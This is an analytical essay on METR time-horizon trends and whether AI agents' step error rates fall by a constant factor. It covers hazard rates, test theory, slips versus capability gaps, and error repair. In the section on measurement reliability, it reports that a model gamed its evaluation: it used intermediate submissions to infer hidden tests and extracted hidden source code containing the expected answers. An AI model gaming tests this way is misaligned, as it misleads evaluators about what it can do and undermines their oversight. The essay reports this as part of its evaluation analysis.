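To test whether error rates fall by a constant factor with each generation, researchers would have to give successive models the same steps and count their errors. Studies that do this are hard to find. Fogelson and colleagues derive the falling error rate from the relationship between loss and compute, not from measured step errors.

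Most of the direct evidence compares models of different sizes. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Serval, and Mittal found a modest correlation of 0.36 between step reliability and the logarithm of model size. These results show that step errors can fall as models grow, but they don't show by what factor errors fell each year. Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on the same Towers of Hanoi moves, but chose them to find the cheapest suitable model, not to track progress over time. Some small non-reasoning models did about as well as more advanced reasoning models.

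Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, come closer to a historical series. They tested 15 models released over 24 months on two fixed benchmarks and found only small improvements in reliability. But their reliability score combines consistency, resistance to disturbances and how well a model's confidence predicts its success. One component scores each task as (2*p*−1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. This component drops from 1 to 0 when an agent improves from always failing to succeeding half the time, so it could get worse even if step errors fell substantially.

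Other comparisons between generations measure performance on whole tasks, not how often the models get a step wrong. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) ran three successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash on the same 120 tasks with the same scaffold. They completed 21.0%, 25.3% and 21.2% of the levels on the first trial, so the newest version did about as well as the oldest. *EdgeBench* (2026) found much faster progress on 18 tasks, measured by how much an agent improved its score in two hours. That improvement grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5.

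There is therefore very little direct evidence for a constant factor. A proper test would need at least three generations of models, because two give only one factor, with nothing to compare it to. Sinha and colleagues' task would be a practical starting point, since a program can generate new examples and check every answer. The test would need more steps as models improved, because measuring an error rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 errors. That means 10,000 steps at an error rate of 1% and a million at 0.01%. Even a clear result would apply only to adding numbers, and researchers would still have to show that errors in software work fall at the same rate.

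## Do measured time horizons grow as predicted?

If the hazard rate falls by the same factor every year, the doubling time of the longest time horizon should stay constant. METR's first estimate roughly fit this prediction. Kwa and colleagues fitted a single exponential to the time horizons of the leading models released between 2019 and early 2025, and got a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). But o3, the best of these models, lay further above the line than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006). Fitting only the models from 2024 gave a doubling time of 143 days. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this faster trend, because only seven leading models came out in 2024 and early 2025.

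The January 2026 revision of the task suite barely changed the estimated long-run trend but made the estimated recent trend faster. The table gives METR's doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR published them. The last column converts the revised figures into growth per year.

| Models released since | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6× |
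| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the revised trend since 2019 uses their old horizon estimates. The recent trend got steeper because the estimates for two older models, both versions of GPT-4, fell by 35% and 57%, while those for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

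In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 14 hours 30 minutes in February to about 12 hours. This is a change of about a quarter of a doubling, which makes little difference to a trend that by then spanned more than fourteen doublings.

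A bigger problem was that METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment and colleagues included far longer tasks in their November update to raise that ceiling. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and that the doubling time in METR's original chart was four months. That is close to METR's estimate for models since 2023, but the original headline figure was seven months.

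### Hazard rates since 2019

If the hazard rate is constant, it equals ln 2 divided by the 50% horizon. The table gives this rate per hour of human time. A value above 1 means the agent would fail more than once an hour on average if it could start again after each failure. The last column is the time since the previous model's release divided by the number of times the hazard rate halved in between.

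| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Hazard per hour | Months per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 1,250 | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 277 | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 69 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 12 | 4.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 0.34 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 0.19 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 0.13 | 6.2 |
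| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 0.06 | 2.0 |

Given o3's original horizon of 110 minutes, the hazard fell 3,300-fold from GPT-2 to o3, which is 11.7 halvings, or one every 6.3 months on average.

The individual intervals are too noisy to show whether the rate was constant. The last one, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, is only two and a half months long, so an error in either horizon has a large effect on the estimated rate. Over longer stretches, the hazard halved every 7.3 months between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and about every five months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

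### One rate, two rates or a gradual speed-up?

A doubling time of seven months multiplies horizons by 3.3 a year, so the hazard falls by 70% a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, argues that horizons have since begun growing about tenfold a year, which means they double every 3.6 months and the hazard falls by 90% a year. It predicts that the slower rate will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

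The size of the speed-up depends on the starting date. On the revised tasks, GPT-4's horizon barely changed between the March 2023 version (3.5 minutes) and the November 2023 version (3.6 minutes). The doubling time up to Opus 4.5 is about five months measured from the March version and under four measured from the November version. A trend that starts in 2024 therefore begins just after a lull, and some of its speed may reflect catching up after that lull.

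The way time horizons are measured may also have contributed. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is an unusually easy tenfold increase, and the best models' horizons crossed most of that range in 2024.

Other evidence suggests that progress sped up more than once. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays METR's finding that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured this on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the finding does not translate directly into a doubling time for horizons.

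METR published the January estimates before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so the possible growth rates can be compared against that model's horizon. The table extends Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes at each of METR's three doubling times.

| Doubling time | Predicted for February 2026 | Predicted for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 197 days | 6.9 hours | 19 hours |
| 131 days | 7.9 hours | 37 hours |
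| 89 days | 9.4 hours | 93 hours |

METR's estimate of 12 hours is above all three predictions for February. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate, which includes all three. By November, the highest prediction is nearly five times the lowest, and all three are above 16 hours, the point at which the January task suite stops being reliable.

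Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. After Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra called the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, but did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

It now looks unlikely that time horizons have grown at a single rate since 2019. Every estimate shows faster growth since 2023 than before, and Epoch AI's separate analysis also found a faster trend from late 2024. It is much harder to tell whether the rate changed once or has kept rising, because each period has few leading models, and moving the start of a period by a few months can change its estimated doubling time by more than a month.

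The chain-of-steps formula fits any history of horizons, so a change in the growth rate is weaker evidence against that account than it may seem. But an account that assumes a constant yearly factor has to explain why the factor was about 3 for years and is now nearer 7 or 10.

### Growth on other tasks

The trend could also be specific to METR's tasks. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differ enormously, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Horizons for computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, which puts computer use three to four years behind at a doubling time of seven months. In the chain-of-steps account, computer use has a higher error rate than software, but the rate falls by about the same factor each year.

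Growth can look much faster within software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from large open-source projects, such as the web framework Django. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to its published results, they found a doubling time of around 70 days, about half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

They suspect that the human time estimates distort the trend. The benchmark's annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Compared with the times METR's contractors took, these estimates are too low mainly for the easiest tasks. Weak models solve mostly easy tasks, so their measured horizons are too short, and the rise to the strong models looks too steep.

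The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose the recorded time *t′* depends on the true time *t* as

$$t' = k\,t^{a}$$

A horizon of *h* then appears as *kh*<sup>*a*</sup>. The constant *k* scales every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the trend. The exponent *a* multiplies the logarithm of every horizon, so a true doubling time of *D* appears as *D*/*a*. The exponent would have to be about 2 to turn 143 days into 70, so a task that takes contractors four times as long would have a recorded time sixteen times as long. That is a large distortion, so there may be other reasons for the faster trend.

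WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, gives a result closer to METR's. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis by the benchmark's creator, horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Opus 4.6, with a doubling time of 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). On METR's tasks, horizons doubled about every 4.5 months between the same two models.

Four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need for the WeirdML tasks; nobody timed people doing them. The models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator also estimated times for three tasks, and these were 3 to 8 times lower than the models' estimates. Adjusting all the times to match the creator's estimates brought the horizons close to METR's and lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months, so the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. The pace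 of growth doesn't visibly change in 2024, but only a couple of the tested models are old enough to show what it was before.

### Progress per year or per release?

The WeirdML results also bear on whether errors fall by a constant factor with each release or with each year. The two are equivalent only if releases come at a steady rate, and lately they have sped up. Between June 2023 and April 2025, a new model took the record on WeirdML every five and a half months on average. Between April 2025 and February 2026, a new model took it every two months.

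| Period | New records | Average gain in horizon per record | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to April 2025 | 4 | 2.1× | 5.0 months |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | 5 | 1.35× | 4.6 months |

The doubling time hardly changed, but each new record brought a much smaller gain. Under a constant hazard, the average cut in errors per record fell from 53% to 26%.

This counts against the idea that developers fix a set number of error types per release, because more frequent releases should then have made horizons grow faster. It fits better with explanations in which errors fall as compute and data accumulate. However, the record-holders come from several companies, and most of their confidence intervals overlap with those of the models just before and after. Comparing successive models from one company would be a fairer test.

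### How reliable are the measurements?

METR is more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon, because most of the measurement errors affect all models alike. If the one-hour tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by about the same factor, which doesn't change the growth rate.

ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, with confidence intervals that widened by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

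If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks. In the formula above, *a* would then be less than 1, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. With *a* = 0.9, a measured doubling time of seven months would really be 6.3 months. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this possible bias.

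Measured horizons also depend on the agent's software. In January, METR ran five models on the original tasks using both its old testing system and its new one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes on the old system and 164 on the new one, while o3's was 94 and 78 minutes, respectively. Much of the difference is random variation between runs, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on the old system.

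The shortage of long tasks affects the newest models most. The upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the original tasks to 2.3 times on the revised ones, but for the later Opus 4.6 it was more than five times the estimate.

Cheating can make an even larger difference. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and detected more exploitation of the tests than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. According to eWeek (2026), the model sometimes used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer.

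| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% horizon | Implied hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours (5–40) | 0.061 |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 0.010 |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | under 0.003 |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of at least 4.6 doublings, or more than two and a half years of progress at the seven-month rate. METR's usual rule probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts could overstate its ability, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, and those tasks would then drop out of the calculation.

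METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded, partly from other benchmark results, that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones. This suggests that its true horizon was much closer to 11 hours than to 270. If models cheat more as they improve, the choice of rule for scoring cheating will affect the measured growth rate as well as the horizons.

### Are horizons shorter inside AI companies?

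All these benchmarks use tasks whose results can be scored, which leaves out much of what people do at work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI agents do far worse on the messier work inside AI companies, and that the gap is growing.

Naam compares horizons at 80% success, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. For the same models, estimates on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the estimate on METR's scale is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

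The 26.7 hours, however, comes from converting scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into time horizons, not from a METR measurement. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 1 hour 10 minutes in February. To reach 26.7 hours by September, that horizon would have had to double every 46 days, almost twice as fast as even the 89-day trend. Extending the February figure at METR's slowest and fastest doubling times gives 2.4 to 5.9 hours, which is still 12 to 30 times OpenAI's figure and 16 to 39 times Google's.

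If the companies measure tasks by how long their own employees would take, the same task has a much shorter human time than it would on METR's scale (5 to 18 times shorter, in the case of METR's own code). This difference alone could account for much of the gap.

Impossible tasks could account for more, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Suppose 15% of the tasks people give an agent are impossible, perhaps because a necessary file is missing. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On METR's curve for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is 5.5 times as long as the 94% horizon. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

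But neither explanation would make horizons grow more slowly. If employees always need a tenth of a contractor's time, or if 15% of tasks are always impossible, the internal horizon is shorter but doubles just as often. Naam's more serious claim is therefore that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If that continued, error rates would fall by a smaller factor on real work than on benchmarks.

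Four months at one company is too short to establish this. Employees probably also give better agents harder work, so the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat while the agents improve. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

The best evidence against Naam's claim about growth comes from Kwa and colleagues, who rated METR's longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, as Naam would expect. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. Even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so they were still tidier than most work that employees hand to an agent.

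## Do models slip less, or solve more kinds of problem?

The same per-step error rate ε can describe two very different agents. Suppose ε is 2%. One agent knows how to do every step but slips at random on one in fifty, so it may succeed if it retries a task it failed. The other never slips, but 2% of the steps it meets are of kinds it can't do, so it fails every attempt at a task that contains one. Across a large set of tasks, both agents complete 36% of those with fifty steps, and both have a 50% horizon of 34 steps.

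ε may fall because agents slip less, which makes them more reliable, or because they have fewer gaps in what they can do, which lets them solve more kinds of problem. We can't tell which is happening from a time horizon, but we can find out by running the same agent on the same task several times.

### Repeated runs of the same task

METR normally runs each task six times. Suppose GPT-5 failed only through random slips, at a constant rate that gave it a half-life of 137 minutes (its original 50% horizon). Nearly every task close to that length would then produce both successes and failures. The table compares this prediction with METR's results for tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours.

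| | All six runs succeed | Mixed results | All six runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips only, 90-minute task | 6.5% | 93.3% | 0.2% |
| Slips only, 137-minute task | 1.6% | 96.9% | 1.6% |
| Slips only, 3-hour task | 0.4% | 95.0% | 4.6% |
| Gaps only, 137-minute tasks | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5's results | about a third | about a third | about a third |

Slips at a single constant rate clearly can't produce these results. They could if the rate varied between tasks, but it would have to vary by a lot. GPT-5 has even odds of succeeding on all six runs of a task if its chance of success on each run is 89%, and even odds of failing all six if that chance is 11%. If two such tasks take a human the same time, the hazard rate on the harder one is 19 times that on the easier one. With a gap that large, it is nearly as accurate to say that GPT-5 can do one task and not the other.

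The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian looked at METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. If runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and how long the task takes humans, a model's repeated runs on a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. This figure is high because many tasks are much shorter or longer than a model's horizon. The actual figure was 83%, so mixed results were less than half as common as expected.

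*How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but never on tasks of two to four hours. There were only six of these longer tasks, each run about eight times, for a total of about 48 attempts. If the model had a constant half-life of 59 minutes, it would succeed on about 14% of attempts at a task in the middle of that range, and the chance of 48 failures in a row would be about one in a thousand. Most of the six tasks were cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model in that field because the skills are dangerous.

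Slips still matter, because GPT-5 sometimes passed and sometimes failed a third of these tasks. Suppose its true chance of success is 100% on the third it always passed, 50% on the mixed third and 0% on the third it always failed. Differences between tasks then account for two thirds of the variance in its results, and luck accounts for the rest. Eliminating every slip would raise its success rate from 50% to 67%. On METR's fitted curve for GPT-5, that would make the horizon about 2.4 times longer, or a little over one doubling. Any further growth would have to come from tasks that GPT-5 always failed. This estimate is rough, because some of those tasks may be within GPT-5's reach. An agent with a 5% chance of success on a task will usually fail all six attempts.

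Gaps could also explain the signs that risk rises during a task. The test described earlier measured how long a task must be for one success to be as likely as two successes at a one-hour task. With a constant hazard, that length is two hours. But if an agent either always or never completes a given task, two successes are as likely as one, so the length is only one hour. The measured length, about 1.6 hours on METR's 2026 suite, could therefore come from a mixture of slips and gaps, even if risk doesn't rise within a run.

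### Coverage instead of reliability

The horizon formula also applies to gaps, because it uses only an average over tasks. Halving *u*, the share of steps an agent can't do, doubles the horizon, just as halving its slip rate would.

If an agent reliably solves some tasks and always fails the others, its horizon measures coverage. A two-hour horizon means that the agent can do half of all two-hour tasks, and a user who learns which half can rely on it for those tasks. Running it again on the other half wastes money. But if an agent fails only through random slips, six attempts at a task it has a 50% chance of completing give a 98% chance of at least one success. That is nearly as good as a reliable agent if the user can recognize a correct answer. GPT-5 succeeded at least once in six attempts on about two thirds of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours.

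Repeating a step also gives an agent another chance to slip, but it doesn't add a gap, because the agent either can do that kind of step or can't. The risk from gaps therefore depends on how many different kinds of step a task contains. If this number grows only as the square root of the total number of steps, halving *u* makes the horizon four times longer. Horizons would still grow exponentially, but a seven-month doubling time would require *u* to halve only every 14 months.

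METR excludes the most repetitive work, such as searching ten million words of text for particular items, because it doesn't count a bundle of separate jobs as one long task. This is a problem for the chain-of-steps account, because multiplying the same probability repeatedly best describes the kind of work METR leaves out.

It is always possible to write the chance of success as a product,

$$P = (1-\varepsilon_1)(1-\varepsilon_2)\cdots(1-\varepsilon_n)$$

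where ε<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance of failing at step *i* after getting all the earlier steps right. This holds for any task, including one that nobody could divide among several people. But if the steps depend on each other, there is little reason to expect the ε<sub>*i*</sub> to be equal, or to expect that testing a step in isolation will give the right value. A long task may also need an ability that none of its parts needs, such as choosing a design that will still work after twenty later changes. No short task would reveal that gap.

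### An exponential without steps

Horizons can grow exponentially even if tasks have no steps at all. Item response theory, the theory of exams behind METR's logistic curve, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b*. The chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *a*, the task's discrimination, says how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

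Now suppose that the best models' ability rises linearly with release date *T*, and that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time *t*:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + vT, \qquad b = b_0 + c\ln t$$

Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives the 50% horizon:

$$h(T) = e^{(\theta_0-b_0+vT)/c}$$

This doubles every (*c* ln 2)/*v* years. If all tasks have the same discrimination, the success curve is exactly METR's, with *β* = *ac*.

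The chain-of-steps account is closer to this than it looks. Under a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of success is *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. Define ability as −ln λ and difficulty as ln *t*, and this becomes

$$P = e^{-e^{\,b-\theta}}$$

Success again depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, though the curve has a slightly different form. A hazard rate that falls by a constant factor each year is the same as an ability that rises linearly, so the exponential trend isn't evidence for one account over the other. In the chain-of-steps account, longer tasks are harder because they give an agent more chances to fail, while test theory doesn't specify a reason.

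A METR researcher suggests a possible reason in the comments on *How to game the METR plot*. Tasks may come in levels, with each task made of several from the level below. Getting groceries, for example, consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each task contains three from the level below, the time a human needs triples with each level, so a task's level rises with the logarithm of that time. A model that climbed one level every eleven months would then double its horizon every seven months.

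The post argues that the exponential follows almost automatically from METR's method, because each model's overall score was enough to recover the trend, without data on which tasks the model had solved. METR staff replied that other curves give the same trend. They attribute it to tasks being spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and scores rising at a roughly constant rate. The range from one second to thirty hours covers nearly 17 doublings, so on a perfectly even scale each doubling would hold 6% of the tasks. A score that rose by ten percentage points a year would then double the horizon about every seven months. The method doesn't guarantee this, because scores could have risen at some other pace.

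### Does difficulty follow the logarithm of time?

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks from five benchmarks using only which models had solved them, then compared these estimates with METR's human completion times. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, which explained 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a task taking humans 2.26 times as long.

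Liu and colleagues then used this line to predict human times on other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contests, 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the fastest human team's time, although they left out the tasks that no model had solved. When they converted the best models' abilities into human time, the horizon doubled about every six months. Since human time grows 2.26-fold with each unit of ability, ability rose by about 1.7 units a year.

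This supports the test-theory derivation, since the analysis uses no steps or hazard rates. The analysis isn't fully independent of METR, because METR's human times set its scale. It also can't show whether models slip less. Liu and colleagues counted a METR task as solved if a model succeeded in at least half its runs, so a model that always succeeded got the same result as one that succeeded 60% of the time.

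The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, supports the other half of the derivation, that ability rises linearly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the index's method, which assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a discrimination, much as in the formula above. Estimated ability rose linearly over time, even though the calculation used no release dates or compute figures.

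The index has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says that when the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. It also reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. At five points per doubling, 14 points a year implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, the same as METR's figure for models released since 2023.

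The conversion is approximate. The table uses METR's revised horizons. Its last column would be constant if horizons grew exponentially with the index.

| Model | Index | 50% horizon | Points per doubling since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| o3 | 147.1 | 2 hours 1 minute | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | about 12 hours | 2.8 |

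Horizons may be growing somewhat faster than the index implies, but the last figure is very uncertain. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, that figure would be 8.7.

Whether ability rises linearly also depends partly on how the scale is defined. Item response theory assumes that success follows a logistic curve and spaces abilities accordingly. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but stretch some parts of the scale more than others. So to explain the exponential growth of horizons, the theory also needs a reason why ability on this scale rises by similar amounts each year, just as the chain-of-steps account needs a reason why errors fall by a constant factor.

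### Longer tasks that are no harder

The constant-hazard model is stricter than test theory because it fixes how quickly difficulty rises with task length. Doubling a task's human time must double the total risk. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with this prediction.

Under a constant hazard, an agent that completes 90% of two-minute tasks should complete only 21% of thirty-minute tasks. But if the longer tasks are no harder, it completes close to 90% of those too. To match that result, the hazard per minute would have to be about 15 times lower on the thirty-minute tasks. A Weibull curve allows the hazard to fall steadily, but it can't have a flat stretch with a slope on either side.

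One explanation is that people spend much of the extra time on things that carry little risk for a language model, such as typing and looking up documentation. The tasks may happen to need similar abilities, in which case an agent that can do one can usually do the rest. Errors in the human times could also make the slope look flatter than it is, because 29% of METR's tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a valid measurement. In any of these cases, human minutes in this range are a poor measure of how many chances a model has to fail.

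The flat stretch is also a problem for the simple test-theory derivation, which assumes a straight line. But when Nguyen and Fithian fitted a model that allowed for the flat stretch, its ability estimates correlated almost perfectly with the logarithms of METR's published horizons (*R*² = 0.996). The model's corrected horizons matched METR's figures less closely. METR's chart may therefore work better as a record of ability than as a measure of task length. Its straight line would then mean that ability has risen steadily, while true horizons grew unevenly, with a jump as models crossed the flat stretch.

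The correction matters most for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and hardly at all for the strongest models. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep following the logarithm of time beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours. If week-long tasks were little harder than day-long ones, horizons would rise sharply without any change in the pace of AI research. If they were much harder, the exponential trend would slow.

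### Training aimed at the tasks

If a model's horizon depends on which kinds of problem it can solve, developers can lengthen that horizon by training the model on those kinds. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this was easy in 2025. The best models' horizons were then between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. These tasks had public descriptions, and many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs. A company could commission practice problems of the same types, and solving one or two more tasks would noticeably lengthen its model's horizon.

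The post doesn't accuse any company of doing this on purpose. AI companies train for METR's subjects because they want models that are good at machine learning and programming anyway. That training would close gaps on the test faster than in fields that companies care less about, so the horizon would overstate progress in those fields. Epoch AI acknowledges that its capabilities index has a similar weakness, because developers can optimize their models for the benchmarks in it.

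METR's January 2026 revision more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, so individual tasks now matter less. A larger suite doesn't remove the bias if its tasks still come from the fields that companies train for most. But a few lucky or well-rehearsed tasks can't account for six years of growth, and METR has found similar trends in other fields.

Targeted training can also reduce slips, so a longer horizon after such training doesn't prove that a gap has closed. The tasks that improve help show which happened. If practice on cybersecurity contests filled a gap, the model would go from always failing a group of those tasks to always solving them, with little change on unrelated work. Fewer slips in general operations, such as editing files or keeping track of earlier results, would help on tasks of every kind.

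### How to tell slips from gaps

Several other observations would separate the two explanations:

| Observation | If slips dominate | If gaps dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Where failed runs of one task go wrong | At different steps | At the same step |
| One operation repeated many times | Success falls with each repetition | Success stays level |
| A worked solution to the hardest step | A small improvement | Constant failure becomes frequent success |
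| A new generation of models | Mixed results gradually become reliable | Constant failure turns directly into constant success |

The single-step experiments show that models do slip, but they could reveal few gaps because they mostly used steps the models already knew how to do. On METR's tasks, models show both slips and gaps, and repeated runs suggest that gaps cause more of the differences.

The comparison between generations would be especially useful, because it tests what drives the growth in horizons and not only why one model fails. If models improve by slipping less, most tasks should give mixed results for several successive models. Raising a task's chance of success from 11% to 89% takes a 19-fold fall in the hazard rate, or a little over four halvings. That is about two and a half years if the hazard halves every seven months, and about a year and a half if it halves every four.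 If models instead improve by closing gaps in what they can solve, many tasks should go from six failures to six successes between one model and the next. METR has published its raw data, so researchers could count how often each pattern occurs.

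## What if agents can repair their mistakes?

So far, the chain-of-steps account has treated every mistake as fatal. In practice, an agent that writes a faulty line of code often sees an error message and corrects the line, and only the mistakes it leaves unrepaired fail the task. In this section, ε is therefore the chance of making any mistake at a step, fatal or not. The recovery rate *r* is the share of mistakes that the agent notices and repairs in time. A step then fails the task with probability ε(1 − *r*), and the 50% horizon becomes

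$$n_{50} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\varepsilon\,(1-r)}$$

An agent that makes a mistake on 2% of steps and repairs half of its mistakes has a horizon of about 69 steps. If it repairs 90% of them, the horizon is about 347 steps, although it makes mistakes just as often.

Halving the share of mistakes that go unrepaired doubles the horizon, just as halving ε would. Horizons could therefore grow exponentially even if models kept making mistakes at the same rate, as long as the unrepaired share fell by a constant factor with each generation. If ε and the unrepaired share each halved every 14 months, horizons would double every seven months. METR's trend can't show how much each contributes, because the horizon depends only on their product.

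Repairs also take steps, and the agent can make new mistakes during them. If each repair takes ten steps, with the same ε of 2% and *r* of 90%, the horizon drops from 347 steps of original work to about 285. If each repair takes 50 steps, the horizon drops to about 88.

### Do newer agents repair more?

Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed runs by GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) and 32 by o1, and sorted them by what went wrong.

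| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

An agent that repeats a failed action has usually had a chance to see that it failed, so repeating it is a failure of repair. Such repetition accounted for 39% of GPT-4's failed runs and 6% of o1's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But o1 gave up too early in half its failed runs, which fails the task just as surely. The comparison also covers only failed runs, and o1's were on harder tasks. Measuring *r* would require counting the mistakes in successful runs too.

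*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents on 200 long tasks on the live internet, such as using several websites to plan a trip. A run counted as a full success only if it met every item on a checklist, which averaged six items. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of the tasks with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200.

Some of the extra steps went into work that simply takes more than 100 steps, so the 32-point gain doesn't measure repair. But it shows that many unfinished runs were still on course or could get back on it. The agents could work around obstacles. When a website blocked access, Opus sometimes found an archived copy of the page. In 23 runs where a product page failed to display, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the details from the page's source code.

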